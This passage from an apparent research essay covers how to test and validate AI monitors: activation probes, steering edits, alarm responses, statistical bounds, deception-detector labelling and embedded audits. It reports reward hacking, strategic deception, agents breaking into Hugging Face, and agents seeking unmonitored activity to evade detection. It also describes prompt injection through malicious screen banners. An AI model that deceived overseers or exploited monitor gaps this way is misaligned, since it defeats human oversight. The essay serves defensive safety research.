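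This strengthens the case for activation monitors. Reasoning that a model doesn't write down still has to take place in its activations, and Goodfire's probes caught reward hacking that readers of the reasoning had missed. But probes can't simply replace those readers. A language model reading an agent's reasoning can notice a kind of misconduct that nobody listed in advance, whereas a probe needs examples of what it should detect. Developers often find and label those examples by reading what models write, so they have less to train probes on when models write less. The probes that Chrabąszcz and colleagues tested also missed most cases in which a model's reasoning and answer differed in harmfulness.

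OpenAI currently uses both signals but doesn't rely fully on either. Its system card for GPT-6 Astra, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, calls the model's underlying alignment the main protection against misaligned behaviour in large public deployments. Monitoring adds visibility and a further layer of defence.

### What an alarm should trigger

How useful an alarm is depends on the response it triggers. AISI's technical primer mentions automated safeguards and human review, and in practice operators have at least five options. The table roughly estimates the false-alarm rate that would be tolerable for each in a service that handles a million exchanges a day. The estimates are based on figures from deployed systems where they exist.

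| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Tolerable false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the response | A user loses a legitimate answer | Below about 0.1% |
| Hold it for a person | A delay, and a few minutes of staff time | About 0.1% |
| Pass it to a second check | A little computation | 5% to 10% |
| Alter the activations | A slightly different answer, if the edit is mild | Perhaps a few per cent |
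| Log it for later | Storage, and time if someone reads it | Almost any rate |

The first limit is how many exchanges a system can stop and still be practical to deploy. Anthropic's classifiers stopped 0.38% of exchanges in 2025, which Cunningham and colleagues say made the system hard to deploy. The classifiers now stop 0.05%.

The number of reviewers limits how many alarms humans can review. Ten people who each review alarms for six hours a day, at three minutes per alarm, can handle 1,200 a day, or 0.12% of the traffic. An operator with 10,000 agent sessions a day could send the same team 12% of them.

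Logging can tolerate the most false alarms and prevents the least harm, but it lets an operator connect events that look harmless separately. The agents' messages in May, the alert in June and the outage in July would have been more alarming to someone who had seen all three.

### Editing the activations instead of stopping

Altering the activations is the least familiar of these responses. Garg, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, describe a system that lets a model keep writing but steers it away from harmful text. They first sort the activations from a set of training responses into 800 recurring patterns. Each pattern gets a score according to how often it turns up in harmful responses. Suppose 30% of all the training responses are harmful, and one pattern appears in 40 responses, of which 30 are harmful. To avoid reading too much into small numbers, the software adds ten imaginary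 responses with the average share of harm:

p = (30 + 10 × 0.3) / (40 + 10) = 0.66

It then rescales p so that the average share becomes 0 and certain harm becomes 1, which gives (0.66 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.51.

As the model writes, the software finds the pattern nearest to each new token's activations. If the pattern's score is above 0, which marks it as harmful, the software finds the most similar harmless pattern and turns the activations partway toward it, keeping their overall size the same. A higher score means a larger turn. The edit changes which token the model picks next. The match triggers the edit directly, without a separate alarm.

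Garg and colleagues compared TRACE with other ways of changing a model's behaviour. These are the results for Qwen3-8B on WildGuard, one of the two datasets they used. The middle column covers prompts that originally drew harmful responses, and the last column covers prompts that originally drew safe ones, some of which were already refusals.

| Method | Attacks that still succeed | Refusals on safe prompts, before and after |
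|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 87% | 25% |
| A safety reminder in the prompt | 29% | 25%, then 33% |
| Pushing every response towards refusal | 0% | 25%, then 97% |
| Pushing towards refusal only when the prompt looks harmful | 28% | 25%, then 49% |
| TRACE | 31% | 25%, then 25% |

Across three models and two datasets, TRACE never changed the refusal rate on safe prompts by more than about 1.2 percentage points. Its main advantage is that a mistaken edit usually still leaves the user with an answer. Its protection varied widely, with between 6% and 59% of attacks still succeeding. In the worst case, Llama on WildGuard, a simple reminder in the prompt worked just as well. For weapons information, these attack success rates are much too high for editing to replace stopping the response.

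Even when the refusal rate is low, an edit could harm safe answers by making them vaguer or dropping a necessary detail. Garg and colleagues checked for signs of damage such as repetitive text, and in three of the six combinations their chosen setting failed to meet one of four quality limits.

TRACE also includes a detector that could stop a response, though the editing doesn't use it. For each token it estimates q, the chance that harm appears there given that none has appeared so far, and combines these into a running risk:

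R = 1 − (1 − q₁)(1 − q₂) … (1 − q_t)

The risk R can only rise as a response continues, so a long harmless response has more chances to set off an alarm. If q stays at 0.01, R passes the paper's threshold of 0.5 at the 69th token. This may partly explain why most of the detector's false alarms on the second dataset, S-Eval, came from the longest fifth of the responses, although a competing detector had the same problem. The detector flagged between 2.7% and 8.1% of safe responses. If it were used to stop text, it would interrupt at least 27,000 of every million harmless answers. As the first layer of a cascade, its flag rate would be in the same range as that of Anthropic's probe.

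### Evidence that persuades people

Each response in the table applies to a single exchange or session. Withdrawing a model or halting a training programme is a much bigger decision that people must be convinced to take. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* argues that evidence from a model's internal states will rarely be enough to convince them.

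The essay considers a deception probe that fires suspiciously, for example more strongly when researchers give the model a fake chance to escape. Suppose the model has done nothing recognisably wrong, or its action is so complicated that nobody can see the harm in it even after an explanation. Redwood expects those in charge to refuse to give up a valuable system on the basis of the probe's score alone, even if the method has strong theoretical and experimental support. The evidence therefore has to rest at least partly on behaviour that people can understand.

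Decision-makers have some reason to want behavioural evidence before acting on a probe's alarm. Probes have fired on harmless sentences because the sentences shared the phrasing of a harmful dataset, and an executive who asks whether an alarm is another such case should get an answer that doesn't come from the same probe. But if a model's misconduct is too subtle for people to understand, requiring behavioural evidence means that nobody acts in the very situation where a monitor of internal states was supposed to help.

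Redwood still sees some uses for internal evidence. A probe can point researchers to inputs on which the model does something plainly wrong, although an overly aggressive search might make any model look bad. A probe can also support one reading of an ambiguous action, such as apparent sabotage that might have been a mistake. Staff who trust the probe can take smaller precautions on their own authority, and a company can commit in advance to acting on a given signal.

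Deployed systems already follow much of this advice. Anthropic's probe passes exchanges to a classifier automatically, and this step uses few resources, so nobody has to be persuaded first. In OpenAI's layers, a probe's alarm can start an investigation that collects the agent's actions, so the people in the top layer can review its behaviour as well as a score. TRACE records the patterns it found and edited, which could help a reviewer, but a language model gave consistent names to only 53% of the 796 patterns it was asked to name.

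Behavioural evidence doesn't guarantee a response either, as Redwood notes. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff were looking at what the agents had done, and they let the evaluation run. The 30-minute rule is the kind of advance commitment Redwood suggests. Under it, responders pause the agents if they can't show that an alert is false, even if they aren't convinced it is real.

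## How can a monitor be tested against failures nobody has seen?

A test set can contain only failures that someone has already found or imagined, but an operator also wants to know how a monitor will handle other failures. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) presents fixed tests as a way to measure known risks. OpenAI supplements these with monitoring during training and use, and with adversarial auditing, in which testers try to provoke misbehaviour. Auditing may reveal a new kind of failure, but the operator still has to ask how the monitor will handle those that remain undiscovered.

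### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a monitor catches all n failures in a test. If its true miss rate is m and the tests are independent, the chance of that result is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the miss rate is the value of m at which this chance falls to 5%:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

| Failures tested | Missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
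|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

If a company's agents cause ten serious failures a year and the company wants at most a 1% chance that its monitor misses any of them, the monitor needs a miss rate of about 0.1%. Showing this takes 3,000 tests without a miss.

The tests also have to be independent. Developers often start from a few scenarios and have a language model rewrite each one many times. If 3,000 tests are 100 rewrites each of 30 scenarios, and the monitor reacts the same way to every rewrite of a scenario, the developers have effectively run only 30 tests, and the bound is 9.5%.

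A larger problem is that the bound covers only failures drawn from the same source as the tests. Let v be the share of future failures that are of a new kind. In the worst case the monitor misses all of them, so the bound on its overall miss rate is

(1 − v) × 3/n + v

If v is 5%, the bound is about 6% after 300 clean tests and 5.1% after 3,000, and more tests cannot bring it below 5%.

Statisticians can estimate v, the chance that the next incident is of a new kind, from past incidents with a method that goes back to Alan Turing and I. J. Good. If an operator sorts 200 incidents into kinds and finds 12 kinds that occurred only once, the estimate is 12 in 200, or 6%. The true figure is probably higher, because the operator's log contains only incidents that somebody noticed and so under-represents failures that monitors and people both tend to miss. The estimate also assumes that next year's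 models will fail in the same ways as last year's.

### The argument from aircraft software

Engineers had a similar dispute over aircraft software, where the usual target for the most critical systems is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no test programme could show that software meets this target. By the same reasoning as the 3/n rule, a test would have to run for about three billion hours, or 342,000 years, without a failure. Running 1,000 copies at once would still take 342 years.

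*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reached the same conclusion from a different calculation. If a program has run for t hours without failing, and nobody had strong grounds for confidence beforehand, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is only about 50%. A thousand hours without failure therefore justify modest confidence about the next thousand hours and very little about the next million.

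Butler and Finelli also rejected the shortcut of having separate teams write several versions of a program and multiplying the versions' failure rates. This works only if the versions fail independently, and showing this at such low rates would take as much testing as before. The same objection applies to multiplying the miss rates of two AI monitors. To verify the combined rate, the operator has to test the monitors together on the kinds of attack that matter.

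Monitors don't have to be as reliable as aircraft software, since a miss rate of 1% or 0.1% would often be valuable, and each test takes seconds. But representative tests are harder to choose, because nobody can draw a random sample of the ways a future AI system will misbehave. Aircraft engineers knew roughly what conditions their software would meet and could, in principle, sample from them.

### What a detector can learn from normal data alone

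A distance signal seems to avoid the problem because its developers need examples only of normal operation. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), which extends a 2022 conference paper, Fang, Li and colleagues worked out when this can succeed. They define the task as learnable if an algorithm that sees only normal examples approaches the lowest error any of the available detectors could achieve as the number of examples grows. This must happen for every kind of unfamiliar data under consideration, at a rate that holds for all of them.

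If unfamiliar data may overlap with normal data, no algorithm can reliably find the best detector from normal data alone, unless it has only one to choose from. Suppose 10% of an agent's normal sessions include a bulk download, as do 50% of sessions with a new kind of failure, and the other failed sessions are easy to recognise. If a share α of sessions fail in this way, a detector that ignores bulk downloads misjudges 0.5α of all sessions, while one that flags every bulk download misjudges 0.1(1 − α). Flagging is better only if α is above one in six. Normal sessions contain no information about α or the 50%, so collecting more of them wouldn't help the algorithm choose.

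Fang, Li and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the task isn't learnable even when failures never look like normal data. Any finite sample leaves out some normal inputs, and an algorithm can't tell these from failures it has never seen. A request in Welsh, for example, might be either. For detectors built from ordinary fully connected neural networks, the task is learnable in this setting only if the number of possible inputs is finite.

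Text of limited length does satisfy that condition, but with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. A guarantee that depends on sampling from that many texts has no practical value for a chatbot.

Results are better in narrower settings. If normal data come from one of a finite number of sources, and inputs stay within a bounded range, the task is learnable exactly when a "compatibility" condition holds. For each source, a single detector must come close to both the fewest possible false alarms and the fewest possible misses, whichever of the failures under consideration occurs. This is plausible when failures look very different from normal operation, for example when an agent that only files invoices begins to scan a network. But checking the condition requires specifying the failures under consideration, so it remains an assumption for failures that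 nobody has described. Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that developers should not expect any one detection algorithm to work in every setting.

Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-distribution (OOD) Detection*, consider these results too pessimistic, since such detectors work reasonably well in practice. They distinguish uniform learnability, which roughly requires one amount of data to be enough in every case, from non-uniform learnability, which lets the amount depend on the case. Several tasks that are impossible under the uniform definition become possible under the non-uniform one. This improves the theory but helps less with validation, because developers can't tell whether they have collected enough data if the amount needed depends on a failure nobody has seen.

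Even a detector that satisfied every condition would recognise only unfamiliar data, so it would still need a second check to judge harm.

### Why calibration guarantees lapse

The threshold-setting procedures described earlier can guarantee a false-alarm rate without any assumptions about how the monitor works. This is because a new harmless case is equally likely to rank anywhere by score among harmless calibration cases from the same source (leaving ties aside). If there are 99 calibration cases and the threshold is their highest score, the new case has a 1% chance of exceeding it.

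The argument fails when the new case comes from a different source, because the positions are no longer equally likely. Suppose harmless scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the operator sets the threshold at 1.645 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. If users' habits change and the mean rises to 1, the false-alarm rate becomes 26%. More calibration data from the old traffic would not help the operator estimate this new rate, because it would only make the original 5% more precise.

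A fall in scores is more dangerous than a rise because it produces fewer complaints. If harmful cases have a mean score of 3 and the same spread, the monitor misses about 9% of them. If a change in the model then lowers all scores by 1, the false-alarm rate drops to 0.4%, which looks like an improvement, but the miss rate rises to 36%.

An operator can detect the change in harmless scores because harmless cases are plentiful every day, but harmful cases are too rare for the same check. These procedures can also limit the miss rate if the operator calibrates on harmful cases, but the limit then applies only to the kinds of harm in that sample.

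### When a probe detects the wrong thing

A monitor may score almost perfectly on known failures by detecting something other than the failure itself. *The Probe Detected the Banner, Not the Attack* (2026) examines a probe meant to protect agents that view a computer's screen and operate the computer. An attacker can target these agents by planting instructions on a web page, for example in a banner laid over it. The researchers replayed recorded browsing tasks through Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads both images and text, with and without a malicious banner. A linear probe on the model's activations distinguished runs with the banner from runs without it, with an AUROC of 0.998.

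The labels recorded only whether a banner was present, so the probe may have been detecting the banner itself rather than the model's internal recognition of malicious instructions. To test this, the researchers made a second banner that looked the same but contained scrambled, meaningless text.

| Comparison | What differs between the screens | How well the probe's scores separate them |
|---|---|---|
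| Malicious banner and no banner | The presence of a banner, and what it says | AUROC of 0.998 |
| Scrambled banner and no banner | The presence of a banner | Can be just as high |
| Malicious banner and scrambled banner | What the banner says | Not reliably |

Only the last comparison isolates malicious content, and there the probe was unreliable. An ordinary cookie notice on a website might set off the same alarm. According to the study, these controls don't prove that the probe ignores content altogether. The activations may well contain information about what the banner says, and a probe trained on the right comparison might find it.

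The researchers also tested attacks hidden in a page's code or in the results of tool calls. A baseline that used only four metadata numbers, and no activations, scored almost perfectly on these. The researchers attribute this to how the test pairs were built. For instance, an attack made by adding text to a clean page may always be longer than the original. Any probe would then score high, whether or not it detected the attack.

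These results suggest two controls for any monitor. The first is to train a simple classifier on superficial features such as length, format and source. If it performs as well as the monitor, the test doesn't show that the monitor has learned anything deeper. The second is to pair every harmful case with a harmless one that looks similar, and to report how well the monitor separates the two. For example, a monitor for stolen passwords should also be tested on agents that read a password file because the user asked them to.

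The remaining control, which comes closest to a test on unseen failures, is to leave a whole type of failure out of training and test the monitor on that type alone. Developers also have to keep that type out of every other decision, including which layer to read and where to set the threshold. The tests on omitted prompt collections in an earlier section took a similar approach, and scores dropped substantially.

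Developers can estimate how a monitor will handle new types of failure by leaving out one known type at a time when they build it, then testing it on that type. This requires many types as well as many examples. Suppose they have ten types with 1,000 examples of each, and the monitor always detects the omitted type. They have run ten tests of how it handles a new type, not 10,000, so the 95% upper bound on the share of types it would miss is 26%. Lowering that bound to 1% would require about 300 types, randomly sampled from those that will occur. In practice, the types tested are the ones researchers thought of, and the others may be harder to detect.

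Synthetic test cases may also be a poor guide to real failures for monitors that read text. AISI's *Attack policy selection can make monitor evaluations misleading* (2026) reports that a single monitor's miss rate ranged from 0.2% to 23% depending on how the researchers generated the attacks. Davies (2026), in *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators*, adds that synthetic transcripts can carry visible traces of how they were made, and that these traces affect the monitor's output. A developer who reports a miss rate therefore also needs to argue that the synthetic cases are informative about real ones. Davies describes making that argument convincingly as an open problem.

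### Planted failures and uncertain labels

Researchers who have no natural examples of a failure can train a model to misbehave under conditions they choose, so they know which outputs to label as failures. Much of the evidence on distance signals and mechanistic anomaly detection comes from models trained this way, with a trigger word or a hidden rule. But many monitors are supposed to detect why a model misbehaved, which these labels don't record.

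In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), Smith, Chughtai and Nanda of Google DeepMind examine the hardest case, strategic deception, in which an AI system systematically tries to create a false belief to bring about some outcome. They argue that nobody has a trustworthy set of examples of it, so nobody can measure how well a detector works.

A planted failure may look like deception without being an attempt to deceive. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may be modelling what its owner believes, or it may have learned that whining opens doors. Similarly, a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice has probably just learned to produce falsehoods in response to a cue, and there is little reason to think it is trying to make Alice believe anything. To tell the difference, researchers have to change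 what the model believes about its audience and see whether its behaviour changes too.

Prompting a model to deceive doesn't solve the problem either. One widely used test tells a model that it is a secret agent guarding documents under the White House and that the President is asking about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the President that everything was secure. It also described its rigid posture and steady voice, as a novelist would. The test labels the answer dishonest, but writing a character who lies isn't the same as lying to the reader. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. They point out that the question may itself prompt the model to consider whether the scenario is real.

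A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to give any other answer. If the prompt had changed Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was an honest mistake, and a good deception detector should not flag it.

Wrong labels can make a worse detector score higher than a better one. Suppose 300 transcripts are labeled "deceptive", but in 60 of them the model was only playing a role. A perfect detector of strategic deception would flag only the other 240 and appear to miss 20%. A crude detector that responds to any false statement would flag all 300 and appear perfect, so a developer who trusted the labels would choose it.

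Smith and colleagues consider several ways round the problem and find that each leaves some of it in place.

Researchers could look for known falsehoods, meaning statements that contradict what the model believes. These are easier to produce than strategic deception, but researchers still have to establish what the model believes.

Researchers could also take labels from the model's written reasoning, counting a case as deceptive when the reasoning includes an intention to deceive. Such positive labels are usually reliable, but any deception the model doesn't write down would be labelled "honest". The test would then count a correct detection of that deception as a false alarm, and would give a high score to a probe that only detected talk of deceiving people.

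Researchers could also implant a false belief by training a model on invented documents. The belief doesn't always take hold, especially if it is implausible. If they also train the model to conceal the belief, they can no longer check whether it took hold by asking the model. They would need to find some other behaviour that the belief affects.

Natural incidents involve real actions, which are better evidence of a model's goals than its words are. But they also have more possible explanations, because nobody controlled the conditions. Monitors can be tested on one such incident from July 2026, when AI agents broke into Hugging Face. However, those agents described their plans openly in their reasoning, so the incident can't show whether a monitor would catch an agent that doesn't reveal its plans there.

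A detector trained on simple, planted deception may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues argue that nobody can currently check whether it does, and that developers will want evidence before they pause a deployment because of a detector's output. They don't claim that the detector will fail. If deception had a common internal mechanism, a probe could learn it from any clear example, but whether it has one is an open empirical question.

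There is already some evidence against relying on a common signal. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) tested small models on a toy task and found that detection fell from 96–100% to 0–21% when training had paired the harmful behaviour with a sincere-seeming justification.

Planted failures are most useful for rejecting monitors. If a probe can't detect a simple backdoor in the model it was built for, an operator has good reason to doubt it, although a detector of strategic deception might correctly ignore a backdoor that is only a trained reflex. A success shows only that the monitor can detect failures constructed in that way. Any wider claim needs a separate argument that the planted failures resemble natural ones.

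### When a test result expires

A test result applies to one monitor attached to one version of a model. After the model is updated, a probe's threshold may no longer give the same miss rate, as the earlier comparisons of model versions showed. Test cases can also become invalid. Smith and colleagues warn that a scenario designed to elicit deception from one model may elicit different behavior from another. In one test, a user asked Gemma 3 for help with a weapon and allowed only a one-letter answer. The model often gave a wrong letter but then explained that it had done so to disrupt the user's plan, so the response hardly counts as deception.

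Developers could save effort by replaying stored transcripts of old failures through the new model and applying the probe to the new activations. This shows how the new model represents text that the old model wrote, but not what its activations look like when it misbehaves itself, which it may do in a different way. Testing on failures the new model produces avoids this problem but takes more work. To keep the bound at 1% through monthly updates, the probe would have to catch all of 300 new failures each month, or 3,600 a year.

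A test set also becomes less informative with reuse. When a monitor misses a case, its developers adjust it until it catches that case. If the monitor then catches every case in the set, the result shows that the repairs worked, but no longer indicates how the monitor handles failures it wasn't built to catch.

Tests of monitors that read a model's written reasoning may stop being valid sooner, because that reasoning is becoming less reliable as models improve. Training a model against its monitor can also make the monitor less reliable, and OpenAI expects written reasoning to become harder to monitor if training puts enough pressure on it. According to AISI's technical primer, many monitoring techniques are new and their limits are poorly understood, so there is little experience to show how long test results stay valid.

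### Audits of separate claims

"The monitor works" is too vague to test. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that outside evaluators work inside an AI company and try to verify or falsify specific claims that it makes about safety. Apollo, which tests AI systems for covert misbehaviour, would carry out such evaluations itself and so has an interest in the idea. monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, apply it to the monitoring of a company's internal agents. They list six claims, which include these three:

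| Claim | What it asserts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Monitors run wherever the company uses agents internally | An agent whose activity no monitor receives |
| Capability | If an agent went rogue inside the company, the monitors would detect it | A realistic simulated attack that raises no alarm |
| Trust | The monitors themselves can be trusted | A monitor that lets through misbehaviour it has recognised |

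The counterexamples in the last column are illustrations. Trust is a separate claim because companies often build monitors from their own internal models. If the agent and the monitor share a fault from training, the monitor may tend to accept behaviour it should report.

Estimating monitors' coverage, detection rate and trustworthiness separately shows which improvement would help most. Suppose monitors cover 90% of agents' activity, detect 95% of the failures they see and can be trusted 99% of the time. If these figures are independent, the system detects about 85% of failures. Raising the detection rate from 95% to 99.9% would increase that to 89%, while extending coverage to all activity would increase it to 94%. But the figures may not be independent. An agent trying to avoid detection would look for the uncovered 10%, and in the worst case all of its misbehaviour would occur there.

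Another advantage of coverage is that auditors can check it without any examples of failure. They need a list of the places where agents run and a way to see whether each one sends its activity to a monitor. This takes a lot of access. To estimate how much of OpenAI's agent activity was monitored, Rein and Kaufman spent three weeks with the company's code and the monitors' configuration, and interviewed about a dozen researchers and engineers.

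The capability claim still has the original problem, because it concerns an event that hasn't occurred. OpenAI's description of its monitoring system lists several sources of evidence, including recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current traffic and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents are realistic but biased towards what people notice. If employees notice only blatant misconduct, then catching every case they reported independently shows only that the monitor catches such misconduct. Simulated attacks can be subtler, but they are limited by the testers' imagination. Of these methods, only reading a random sample of unflagged activity can reveal, by accident, a failure nobody imagined.

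A failed test is therefore stronger evidence than a passed one. One unmonitored agent disproves full coverage, and one realistic attack that gets through disproves the claim that the monitors would always detect such an attack. A pass may mean that the auditors didn't look in the right place, so its weight depends on how hard they were able to look. This is why it matters that the terms of an audit are public. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six evaluators would work inside OpenAI for four months, and that OpenAI had agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. One of the evaluators' questions is whether reasoning relevant to subverting OpenAI's controls would be detectable.

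A company can replace its models within four months, so a validation of its monitoring can quickly go out of date. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that assessments of agent monitoring be continuous, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. This suits changing models better than a single certificate would.

### Whether output filters are easier to test

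The same statistics apply to output filters. If a filter catches all 3,000 harmful passages in a test, the upper bound on its miss rate is 0.1% for passages of that kind. The test doesn't show whether the filter would catch a new kind of harm or one disguised in a new way. Developers can also build a filter that responds to superficial features of its test set.

Test cases are easier to label for an output filter than for a monitor that reads activations. An expert can read a passage and decide whether it explains how to make a poison. People disagree about borderline cases, but they can discuss the wording and refine the rule. Testers can also run a proposed command on a disposable machine to see what it deletes. Nobody can see an intention to deceive by inspecting a list of 4,096 activations, so the label has to come from somewhere else, usually the model's behaviour or the instructions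 it received, and both can mislead.

Test cases are also easier to get for filters than for probes. Harmful text can come from any model or from a person, so developers can test a filter on a kind of harm that the deployed model has never produced. They have to test a probe on activations from the model it monitors. If that model has never schemed against its developers, they have no activations from scheming to test the probe on.

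An update to the main model also affects a filter less than it affects a runtime monitor. A separate text classifier classifies a given passage the same way before and after the update, so old test results still hold for the passages tested. The new model writes a different mix of passages, which operators can sample and read.

This advantage disappears when the harm isn't visible in the output. A reviewer may approve code with a well-hidden flaw and so mislabel it in the test set, where a filter that also approves it is scored as correct. A filter for lies has the same problem as a deception probe, because whether a false statement is a lie depends on what the model believes. Smith and colleagues note that many of their objections apply to any method of detecting deception, including asking the model follow-up questions.

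How thoroughly a monitor can be tested therefore depends more on the kind of harm it is meant to detect than on whether it is a probe or a filter. People can label requests for weapons information by reading them, so developers can test a probe that detects these requests almost as thoroughly as a filter, as long as they repeat the tests for each new model. Probes meant to detect what a model intends are the hardest to validate and also the hardest to replace with a filter.
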